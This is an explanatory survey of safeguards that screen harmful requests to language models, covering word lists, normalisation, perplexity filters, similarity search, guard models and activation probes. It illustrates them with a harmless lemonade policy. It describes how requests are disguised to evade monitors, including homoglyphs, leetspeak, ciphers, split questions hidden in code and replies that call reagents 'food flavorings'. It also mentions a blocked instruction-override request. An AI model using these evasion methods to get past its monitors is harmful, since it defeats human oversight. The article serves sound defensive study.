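# Static detectors, single-pass semantic monitors and deliberative safeguards against harmful requests to language models

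## What kinds of safeguard are there, and what do they have to catch?

Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text in response to text. The companies that make these products forbid some uses, such as getting help with chemical weapons or breaking into computers. They enforce these bans first by training the model to refuse. This training often fails, as users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request that get the model to answer it anyway. Ming, Chen and colleagues observe in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) that trained refusals are also expensive to change and provide no backup once a jailbreak gets past them.

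Many companies therefore add a separate safeguard that screens requests, replies or both. The model that answers users is then called the protected model. The safeguard may be a guard model, which is a model used only to judge whether a request or reply breaks a policy. Guard models can be much smaller than the models they protect. The one that Ming and colleagues run at the Chinese company Sangfor has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and screens traffic for much larger models. All of these safeguards deal with harmful requests from users, not with misbehaviour that starts with the model.

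### Three kinds of check

A static detector applies a predetermined test to the surface features of a text. The simplest detectors look for forbidden words. Others match patterns, compare a request with stored examples of past attacks, or flag statistically unusual text (as perplexity filters do). These checks are fast, and it is easy to see why they flagged a request.

A semantic monitor is a classifier that sorts content by its meaning. Its developer trains it on many labelled examples of acceptable and forbidden text. It classifies an input in a single forward pass, which is one run through the network's layers with no intermediate text written. The monitor is reactive, so it classifies what it receives without gathering more information. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, works roughly this way.

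Deliberative safeguards take extra steps before judging a request. Some first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. Others restate the request in plain terms and judge the restatement, or make several altered copies of it and compare how the protected model responds to each. The extra steps require more time and computing power, and are meant to uncover a meaning that a single pass would miss.

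*SoK*, a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), classifies these checks by whether they run before, inside or after the protected model. A check on the input can stop a bad request before the protected model processes it. A check on the output sees what the model wrote, which may be more clearly harmful than the request, but it has to wait for the text. When Wang and colleagues ran the same guard models on inputs and on outputs, checking outputs always added more delay.

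Most safeguards that work inside the model are semantic monitors. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity instead of its text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The protected model already computes this activity when it processes a request, so almost the only extra computation is the probe itself. Installing a probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers who only rent a model over the internet do not have.

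A safeguard's kind and position are otherwise largely independent. A word list can screen replies as easily as requests, and Wang and colleagues tested a reasoning guard, GuardReasoner, on both. Some designs act on both the request and the reply. SmoothLLM scrambles a few characters in several copies of a request, sends every copy to the protected model, and takes a vote over the replies.

### The labels are not standard

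Other papers classify safeguards differently. Wang and colleagues sort guardrails into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based, where LLM stands for large language model. The LLM-based class includes both Llama Guard, which answers at once, and GuardReasoner, which reasons first. SmoothLLM is rule-based in their scheme because it judges replies with a keyword test, but it is deliberative by the definitions above because it tests several versions of the request. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of 33 such systems, calls them all supervisors and divides them into specialised ones, which are trained for the job, and generalist ones, which are ordinary language models instructed to act as judges. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, divides them into safeguard LLMs, programmable LLM guardrails and guardrails that use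 machine learning without a language model.

The word "static" causes the most confusion. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026) it describes defences that depend on fixed datasets or hand-written rules, which is close to the sense used here. Ming and colleagues apply it to trained guard models that their developers freeze at release and never update. In *SoK*, a static defence analyses a request without altering it. When "static" guardrails are reported to have failed a test, the term could therefore refer to a word list or to a capable classifier that had not seen recent attacks. Here a static detector is always a fixed test of surface features. A trained classifier is a semantic monitor, even if it is badly out of date.

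### How people disguise a request

Ming and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harmful request that a guard can miss. The first is a request for a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, as when someone rewrites a forbidden question in classical Chinese. The second is plainly worded but concerns a harm that the guard's training never covered; one of their cases was help with gambling. An obfuscated request, in which someone has changed the wording or form to hide what it asks for, is of the first kind.

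We can use a toy policy to study disguised requests without doing harm. Suppose a company forbids its model to give out lemonade recipes. A word list containing "lemonade" catches the undisguised request, "How do I make lemonade?", every time.

The mildest disguise changes a word's spelling or script. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits, as in "L3m0n4d3". Full stops can break the word up, as in "L.e.m.o.n.a.d.e", and a Cyrillic letter that looks just like a Latin "o" can replace it with no visible change. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), which classifies jailbreaks for defenders, lists all of these, along with translation into languages that have little training text. These methods change the characters in the word but keep its meaning, which anyone who can read the spelling or the language can still understand.

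Encoding goes further and hides the whole text, so a reader must decode the message before judging it. "Lemonade" written backwards is "edanomel". A Caesar cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet turns "lemonade" into "mfnpobef". *Broken-Token* (2025) also lists binary and Base64, a standard scheme for writing computer data in ordinary characters. The boundary with altered spelling is loose (both *Broken-Token* and *BELLS-O* treat leetspeak as an encoding), but it is useful to separate text that a person can read at sight from text that must be decoded first.

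A user can also split the request into pieces. One message might ask how to get the most juice from a lemon, another how much sugar dissolves in a litre of water, and a later one how long to chill a jug. The user can also scatter the pieces through a long document in a single message, with an instruction to put them together and answer the result. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers used this second method to get past an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers, spreading a question through a body of computer code. Each piece is readable and harmless by itself, so a check that judges the pieces one at a time misses the request they form together.

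Stories, euphemisms and riddles leave every word readable and every sentence whole. Euphemisms and riddles hide what a request is about, as in "What is the best way to prepare bottled sunshine, the yellow drink that children sell from a table on the pavement?", which never names lemonade. A story more often hides the purpose. "Write a scene in which a grandmother teaches her grandson to make lemonade, with exact quantities" names the drink, but the fictional frame makes a working recipe look like part of the story. The reply can be disguised too. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", so that a check that read only the reply detected nothing wrong.

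Real attempts mix these families. One of the test sets that Waibl and colleagues used contains 843 configurations, made from 148 building blocks applied singly, in pairs and in larger combinations.

Disguising a request also hurts the attacker, because the protected model answers less accurately when it has to unscramble the request at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of them correctly when asked normally, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split up the question and obscured the reply. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

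An odd form does not by itself show that a request is harmful. "H0w d0 1 b4k3 bread?" does not break the lemonade policy, and a teacher may have good reason to post a puzzle in cipher. Waibl and colleagues therefore label a harmless request as harmless even when it is presented as a jailbreak, and count it as an error when a supervisor flags it.

### Counting catches and false alarms

Recall is the share of harmful requests that a safeguard catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Judging a safeguard requires both. For example, Lakera Guard, a commercial product, had the highest detection rate for jailbreaks in *BELLS-O*, at 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

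Most classifiers give each request x a score s(x), and the safeguard flags the request if s(x) > τ, where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Lowering τ can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate rise together. *CT0* (2026) includes a fast classifier that its developers tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all in adversarial form. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 88.9% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the harmless ones. At 0.2, it caught 95.5% and wrongly flagged 16.2%.

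A false-positive rate of 6.7%, or of 1%, matters more when harmful requests are rarer. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, a safeguard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them and misses 10. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Harmful requests caught | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
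| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.05% | about 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

The last column is the precision. With p for the share of requests that are harmful, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate, it is

precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Better recall hardly helps, because even a safeguard that caught all 100 harmful requests would be wrong in 99 out of 100 flags if its false-positive rate were 1%.

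Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) applied this argument to systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for sick and healthy alike, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson imagined a small site with 1,000,000 log records a day, of which 20 came from intrusions. Even if a detector caught all 20 and raised false alarms on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would be false. Axelsson also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

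The rate of 100 in a million is an assumption, but similar rates do occur. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.01% of messages, also 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this concerns users in distress rather than misuse. False alerts can outnumber true ones even when the events are much more common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers the related problem of AI agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector in the paper scored well on a standard measure of ranking attacks above normal behaviour, but with attacks at 2% of cases and the threshold set to catch 80% of them, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

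Average accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, hides this. In the example above, a safeguard that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time, while the one that catches 90 harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate is right only 99% of the time. It is more informative to fix the false-positive rate at a level users will tolerate and then measure recall. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this at Apple in *Reasoning's Razor*, using a guard model that reasons before it answers. At its default threshold, the guard caught 76.9% of unsafe text and wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe text. When they tightened the threshold until the false-positive rate was at most 1%, recall fell to 13.8%.

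Companies that screen real traffic set their thresholds with this in mind. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of errors that gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chats, and then measured how many attacks got through. In a trial on live traffic, their final system flagged 0.05%, compared with the 0.38% that Anthropic had reported for an earlier version.

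Most public tests are too small to verify rates this low. *CT0* uses 210 harmless requests, so a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.48%. In *BELLS-O*, the leading guard model on undisguised requests had no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, but that result is compatible with a true rate of about 1%. A million harmless requests could therefore produce anywhere from no false alarms to about 10,000.

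## How does static detection work, and why does obfuscation defeat it?

Static detectors use four main methods: matching a text against a list of words or patterns, cleaning up the text before matching, measuring how unusual it is, and comparing it with known attacks. Each tests for a feature that often accompanies a harmful request, so someone who can remove the feature and keep the request will get past the test.

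### Word and pattern lists

Patterns, which programmers usually write as regular expressions, are more flexible than lists of fixed words. One pattern can match both "make lemonade" and "making some lemonade", or allow a full stop between letters so that it also matches "L.e.m.o.n.a.d.e".

Static detectors match characters. A list containing "lemonade" catches the story about the grandmother, but it also flags "When did Beyoncé release Lemonade?" It misses the riddle about bottled sunshine and "Wie macht man Limonade?", which is the same question in German. Adding "sunshine" to the list would catch the riddle, but it would also flag many questions about the weather.

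In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) measured how much rewording weakens a filter of eight patterns that matched phrases from well-known jailbreaks. The filter blocked every jailbreak in the original test set. Maiorano then had a language model write five paraphrases of each of 60 attack prompts, telling it to keep the intent and avoid the trigger words. The share blocked fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and by 25 points for attempts to extract the application's hidden instructions. The rewording took no skill, since one generic instruction to an inexpensive model produced all 300 paraphrases.

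### Normalising the text first

Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, gives the Latin "o" and its Cyrillic look-alike different numbers, so a word spelled with the Cyrillic letter doesn't match the word list. Unicode also includes zero-width characters, which can split a word invisibly. Normalisation reverses such changes before the list is applied.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which is about detecting AI-written text, describes a typical sequence of steps:

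1. Replace look-alike letters, using a table.
2. Convert curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to plain characters.
3. Separate accented letters into letter and accent, and drop the accent.
4. Delete invisible formatting characters.
5. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

Look-alikes need their own table because Unicode's built-in normalisation only merges characters that the standard defines as equivalent. *Data interference* (2025) explains that equivalent characters either should always look and behave the same or share an abstract meaning. Normalisation therefore merges a full-width "L" from a Japanese keyboard with the ordinary "L", because it is a variant of the same letter, but does not merge the Cyrillic letter, which is a different letter with the same shape.

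Normalisation works well on the changes it covers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), it restored, byte for byte, 97% of documents containing invisible characters. Encoded text is harder to handle. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), one input scanner caught look-alike characters, invisible characters and full-width letters, but needed an extra decoding step for Base64 and the encoding used in web addresses. If text has been encoded twice, the scanner must decode and rescan it until nothing changes.

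Each decoder undoes one disguise that its developer thought of. A program can try all 25 shifts of a Caesar cipher and read the text backwards, which would recover "lemonade" from both "mfnpobef" and "edanomel", but these checks will not recover a word from a newly invented cipher. Some decoders also damage ordinary text. A rule that turns 3 into "e" to undo leetspeak also turns "3 lemons" into "e lemons", so it is safer to check both the original and the decoded text. Decoding does not help with the bottled-sunshine riddle, because its words are not disguised.

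### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts badly. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. For a text x made of t tokens, the perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where the sum runs over all t tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token, given those before it. In words, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability.

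Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04, so the perplexity is e^1.04, or about 2.8. If the last token is instead gibberish with a probability of 0.0001, its negative logarithm is 9.21, the average rises to 3.0 and the perplexity rises to 20. The effect is smaller in longer texts. In a 40-token text that is otherwise as predictable as the first one, the same gibberish token would raise the perplexity only to about 3.5. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over short windows of text.

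Interest in these filters grew in 2023, after researchers published GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens that will make a model answer a forbidden request when added to it. The strings are mostly gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated about 1,400 such prompts and scored them with GPT-2, a small language model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set their threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, and caught nearly every prompt with an added string. When they changed the attack to keep perplexity low as well, the strings lost most of their effect.

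Both papers reported weaknesses in their detectors. Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length, because the attacks were long and many of the odd-looking harmless prompts were short. It caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. People write jailbreaks in ordinary sentences, which a language model predicts well. Jain and colleagues' filter also flagged about 6% of harmless instructions, or 9% when it used windows. They considered this too many to reject outright and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defences.

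The filter flags harmless text when the scoring model was trained on little like it. Alon and Kamfonas found high scores for computer code, mathematics, misspelled English and other languages, and some harmless prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Short texts are especially likely to be flagged. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". That single typo pushes the score past 1,000, roughly the best simple threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data. A correct sentence in a rare language can also exceed that threshold if GPT-2's training data included little of the language.

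Attackers have since adapted. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) observes that low perplexity had become a condition that attacks must meet. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, using six protected models and five thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks. The records come from only 100 different prompts, so the test is narrower than the record count suggests, but the filter failed for a general reason. The jailbreaks had perplexities at or below the average for harmless prompts, and a threshold low enough to catch them would have blocked most ordinary traffic.

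Some handwritten jailbreaks read strangely. In *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025), perplexity separated a few types from harmless requests almost perfectly, but did about as well as chance on others. One type was so fluent that it usually had lower perplexity than the harmless requests.

Newer detectors of odd text look at smaller units. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores each token and takes its neighbours into account. *Broken-Token* counts characters per token, without using a language model. Tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, store common words whole but build unfamiliar strings from short fragments. A 613-character English passage took 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token, while the same passage in a Caesar cipher took 294, or 2.1 characters per token. With a threshold between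 2.7 and 2.9, depending on the model, this count distinguished encoded text from plain English with more than 99% accuracy. It adds almost no computation, because the protected model needs the tokens anyway. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also have few characters per token, so the method needs a second tokeniser to tell them from ciphers. It also can't distinguish harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text, such as a teacher's puzzle.

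### Similarity to known attacks

The last method relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, built a store C of 13,811 English attack prompts and gave each new request x the score

s(x) = max f(x)·c, over all c in C

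where f(x) is the request's embedding and the product is its cosine similarity to a stored attack c, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. Similarity search is the least superficial of the four methods, since embeddings carry some meaning, but the test is still closeness to a fixed set of examples.

The filter's results depended on how closely new attacks resembled old ones. With the false-positive rate held to 1%, it caught 92% of English prompts in a test set made up mostly of standard jailbreak templates. It caught 79% to 88% after machine translation into Russian, Chinese or Arabic, so a similarity search can still work after a translation that defeats a word list. It caught only 3% to 6% of a more varied collection of unsafe prompts.

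A larger store doesn't solve this. The score is a maximum, so adding an example can raise a request's score but never lower it, which moves harmless requests closer to the threshold too. When Alanova and colleagues used their whole store instead of a quarter of it, without holding the false-positive rate constant, recall on English prompts rose from 95% to 98% and false positives from 63% to 80%.

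One way to choose the threshold is to measure how far paraphrases usually are from the original sentence. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a hacking contest, used a program to paraphrase each blocked sentence several times. It then used the distances between the paraphrases and the original to set a threshold that another paraphrase would evade with at most a chosen probability. The guarantee applies only to paraphrases from the same program, and a person trying to avoid the filter may write very different ones.

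### The lemonade requests compared

The table shows what the four methods should do with the lemonade examples, based on how the methods work rather than on test results. It assumes that the normaliser repairs look-alikes and leetspeak, and that the store contains only "How do I make lemonade?"

| Request | Word list | List after normalising | Perplexity filter | Similarity search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
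| "How do I make lemonade?" | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| The same with a Cyrillic "o" in "lemonade" | Missed | Caught | Probably caught | Uncertain |
| The same with "L3m0n4d3" | Missed | Caught | Probably caught | Uncertain |
| The same in a Caesar cipher | Missed | Missed without a decoder | Probably caught | Probably missed |
| The same in German | Missed | Missed | Uncertain | Probably caught |
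| Separate questions about lemons, sugar and chilling | Missed | Missed | Missed | Probably missed |
| The bottled-sunshine riddle | Missed | Missed | Missed | Uncertain |
| The grandmother story | Caught | Caught | Missed | Uncertain |
| "When did Beyoncé release Lemonade?" (harmless) | Wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged | Probably not flagged |

Running all four together would catch most of the altered spellings and encodings, but it would also combine their false alarms. The split request and the riddle would still be difficult to detect because their words, spelling and grammar are ordinary. A safeguard has to connect the pieces of the request or work out what the riddle describes.

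### Where fixed rules still help

Static checks remain useful against attacks that someone has already seen. Many users copy jailbreaks from websites, and an operator who finds a new one can add a pattern for it the same day. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) points out that a store of known attacks is also easy to extend, because new examples require no retraining. A pattern always gives the same result for the same prompt, and the operator can look up which rule blocked a user.

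SAFESHIELD, a safety system for small language models that organisations run on their own machines, still uses pattern rules for these reasons. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes an input check that immediately admits any request matching a list of known harmless patterns. It rejects any other request that is flagged by a pattern rule or by Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier from Meta. The remaining requests go to the protected model, and a second set of checks screens the reply.

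The log records each decision and the rule that caused it. In one example, a rule named "block_instruction_override" stopped a request that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and the log rounds the time this took to 0 milliseconds. A harmless question about the capital of France took 917 milliseconds to go through the whole system. The rules are in a configuration file, so operators can change them without retraining anything.

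The complete system blocked 88% of 200 harmful prompts, compared with 69% for the protected model alone, but it also blocked 10.5% of 200 harmless ones. In a separate test, it stopped 104 of 107 handmade evasion attempts, including all 24 with altered typography. Zhou and colleagues did not report how many of these the pattern rules caught alone, so the classifier or the protected model's own refusals may account for many of them. Because harmless patterns take precedence, a harmful request that matches one skips both the rules and the classifier, leaving only the later checks to catch it.

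### Classifiers that stand still

A trained classifier can also be static in the other sense of the word, if its developer never updates it. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly such a classifier goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from WildChat, all dated from February to December 2023. They collected about 900 of the jailbreaks mainly from online forums and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 from archived pages of JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreaks and voted on them, by drawing ten for each day and favouring those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. All were universal jailbreaks, templates that work with many different harmful requests.

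The researchers trained a small language model as a detector on the first month of data and then froze it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. They retrained a second detector every week, treating the labels its current version gave that week's requests as correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the frozen detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining with correct human labels did no better.

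Retraining a detector on its own verdicts works only while attacks change slowly enough for last week's version to label most of this week's attacks correctly. It also needs enough human-labelled data at the start. With one week of such data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly less than the frozen detector. Real attacks probably change faster than the data suggest, because the 3,000 simulated jailbreaks reuse only 76 templates and the study assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

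Piet and colleagues also built a second system, called active monitoring, to find new kinds of jailbreak. It tests what a prompt does to a model, in three steps:

1. A moderation tool checks the protected model's reply, and the process continues only if the reply is harmful.
2. A language model separates the prompt into the jailbreak template and the harmful request inside it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the template, sends each to a small model, and counts how many different types of harm appear in the replies.

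A template counts as a universal jailbreak if it produces five or more types of harm. Counting types keeps a template from qualifying when the model ignores the new requests and answers the original one ten times, because those answers would all contain the same type of harm.

By the definitions used here, active monitoring is a deliberative safeguard. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts, while the retrained detector caught 99.8%. Active monitoring did much better than the retrained detector on two kinds of machine-made attack that were absent from the data. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught 79% of those made with the program GCG and 51% of those made with another program, AutoDAN, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%. The perplexity filters of 2023 caught GCG's gibberish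 almost every time, so a static check that takes little compute could probably have covered much of that gap.

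## How does a semantic monitor reach a verdict in one pass?

A semantic monitor turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the text's meaning, and calculates a score from that vector. The vector comes from a neural network that has learned how people use words by training on a large amount of ordinary text. The network gives each token its own vector, then updates these vectors layer by layer so that each one reflects its context. In "We had a picnic on the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" moves away from the financial meaning.

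The last step is simple arithmetic. If h is the vector for the whole text, the monitor computes

s = w·h + b

p = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function σ converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The monitor flags the text if p is above the threshold τ. Encoder guards, generative guards and activation probes all use some version of this calculation, and differ mainly in where h comes from.

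### Encoder guards

An encoder is a network that produces vectors rather than text. Each token's vector can depend on the words before and after that token. A basic encoder guard averages the token vectors to get h, then applies the formula above.

*Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) argues that this design suits safety classification, which requires understanding a text rather than continuing it. In a model that generates text, each token's vector doesn't reflect the tokens after it. This is less of a limitation because the last token's vector can still draw on the whole text.

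Encoders have a clearer advantage in size. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes an encoder guard with 0.3 billion parameters and compares it with six generative guards using the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. On five sets of prompts, GLiGuard averaged 87.7, while the best of the larger guards, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 89.4. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion, averaged 82.5. GLiGuard's delay was up to 17 times shorter.

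GLiGuard also varies the basic design to make several classifications in one pass. Its input contains the text and a list of possible labels, such as "safe", "unsafe" and 14 types of harm, with a marker before each label. The encoder processes the text and labels together, so the vector at each marker reflects both the label and the text. A small network then scores each marker's vector. The guard flags a prompt if "unsafe" scores higher than "safe" or if any type of harm applies. This rule can raise recall but can also add false alarms.

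Other encoders have a narrower job. Prompt Guard 2, the classifier in SAFESHIELD, for example, looks only for jailbreaks and for instructions planted in a text, according to *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which describes a separate family of encoder guards.

### Generative guards

A generative guard is a language model that answers a question about safety. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, started with Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it to begin its answer with either "safe" or "unsafe". Its input has four parts:

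1. A policy, with numbered categories and a description of what each one forbids and allows.
2. An instruction to assess either the user's messages or the model's replies.
3. The conversation.
4. The required format of the answer.

The second part matters because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In one of their examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo.

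After one forward pass over this input, the guard has a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Suppose the policy forbids lemonade recipes and the request is the riddle about bottled sunshine. The logit is 3.2 for "unsafe" and 1.8 for "safe", and the logits for all other tokens are low enough to ignore. The operator gets a verdict as follows:

1. Take the exponential of each logit: e^3.2 is about 24.5 and e^1.8 is about 6.0.
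2. Divide the value for "unsafe" by the total: 24.5 / 30.5 is about 0.80.
3. Compare the result with the threshold. The guard flags the riddle if τ is 0.5 and lets it through if τ is 0.9.

The score depends only on the difference between the logits, since σ(3.2 − 1.8) is also 0.80. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's vector, so this is the same calculation that an encoder guard makes, with the last token's vector as h and the difference between the two tokens' weights as w. Llama Guard can also list the categories that a text violates, which takes further passes, but the score is ready after the first.

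Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can change it without retraining the guard. To train Llama Guard for this, Inan and colleagues took some harmful examples, removed the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe", so the guard had to learn to use the policy it was given. They tested it on OpenAI's moderation dataset, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories and 0.872 when the input also included a few examples of each category. OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.856.

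A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions that an attacker puts in the conversation. Inan and colleagues warn that such an attack could alter or bypass Llama Guard's verdicts.

### Activation probes

An activation probe takes its vector from the protected model. When that model processes a request of n tokens, each layer produces a vector of activations for every token. A basic probe uses one layer, averages the token vectors x₁ to xₙ, and applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum:

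z = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

p = σ(w·z + b)

The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds only the averaging and the weighted sum, while a separate guard model must process the whole request again. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) built such a probe for Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has 5,376 activations per token in each layer. The probe has 5,377 parameters, one weight for each activation plus the constant b, compared with about 8 billion in the guard model Llama Guard 3.

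In Kramár and colleagues' tests on requests about cyberattacks, the probe they selected cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model instructed to classify the same requests. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the best language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The saving depends on fitting the probe closely to the protected model's activations. Another model's activations have different meanings, so a developer who replaces the protected model must train a new probe.

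### How developers train a monitor

Training starts with a written policy, because people need one to label examples consistently. Each example is a text with a label y, which is 1 if the text violates the policy and 0 if it does not. A standard measure of the monitor's error on one example is

L = −[y·ln p + (1 − y)·ln(1 − p)]

If the monitor gives a text a 0.80 probability of being harmful, the error is 0.22 when the text is harmful and 1.61 when it is harmless. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average error. This usually changes weights throughout the network for an encoder or generative guard, while for a probe it changes only w and b.

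Llama Guard's training and test data contained 13,997 labelled prompts and replies. Inan and colleagues took the prompts from an Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write replies, and asked Meta's red team to label both. Newer projects automate more of this work. Jeon and colleagues, who trained their encoder to judge replies, collected 9,968 prompts, some written by GPT-5.2 and checked by people. They ran the prompts through 16 language models with several kinds of attack, which produced about 563,000 prompt-reply pairs. Seven automated judges then voted on each pair.

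The judges often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to about 0.8 when Jeon and colleagues kept only the pairs that every judge called safe or that at least five called harmful. Filtering gives cleaner labels but removes the borderline cases, which a monitor most needs to learn.

Developers have to choose the harmless examples as carefully as the harmful ones. Suppose all the harmful examples are questions such as "How do I make lemonade?" and all the harmless ones are statements about the weather. A monitor could separate them perfectly by looking for "How do I make". To prevent this, developers add harmless examples that resemble forbidden requests, such as "How do I make orange juice?" and "When did Beyoncé release Lemonade?" Kramár and colleagues included harmless questions about past security breaches and long conversations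 about security that never turned malicious.

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but a much simpler classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. When the researchers replaced the harmful content and kept the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged most of the now harmless requests. Accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100% when the researchers reworded these requests. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

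These failures do not show that all probes are superficial. On Gemma 3 27B, the probes in *False Sense of Security* caught at most 16.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set they had not been trained on. Oldfield and colleagues' linear probe on the same model caught 99% of 200 HarmBench requests, also without training on them. They trained it on WildGuardMix, a collection of 86,800 examples with many disguised requests. The training data may not explain the whole difference, because they also averaged over all tokens in a middle layer, while *False Sense of Security* used the last token in the last layer. Their probe also wrongly flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, another public set. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of these errors to differences between the two datasets' policies.

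### Why a monitor can recognise a paraphrase

Like the embedding models used in similarity search, the network behind a semantic monitor gives similar vectors to phrases with similar meanings. It learned from ordinary text that "lemonade", "Limonade" and "a yellow drink that children sell from a table" occur in similar contexts. Training the monitor finds a direction w that separates forbidden requests from acceptable ones. A new phrasing gets a high score if its vector lies far enough along w, even if none of its words appeared in the monitor's training examples.

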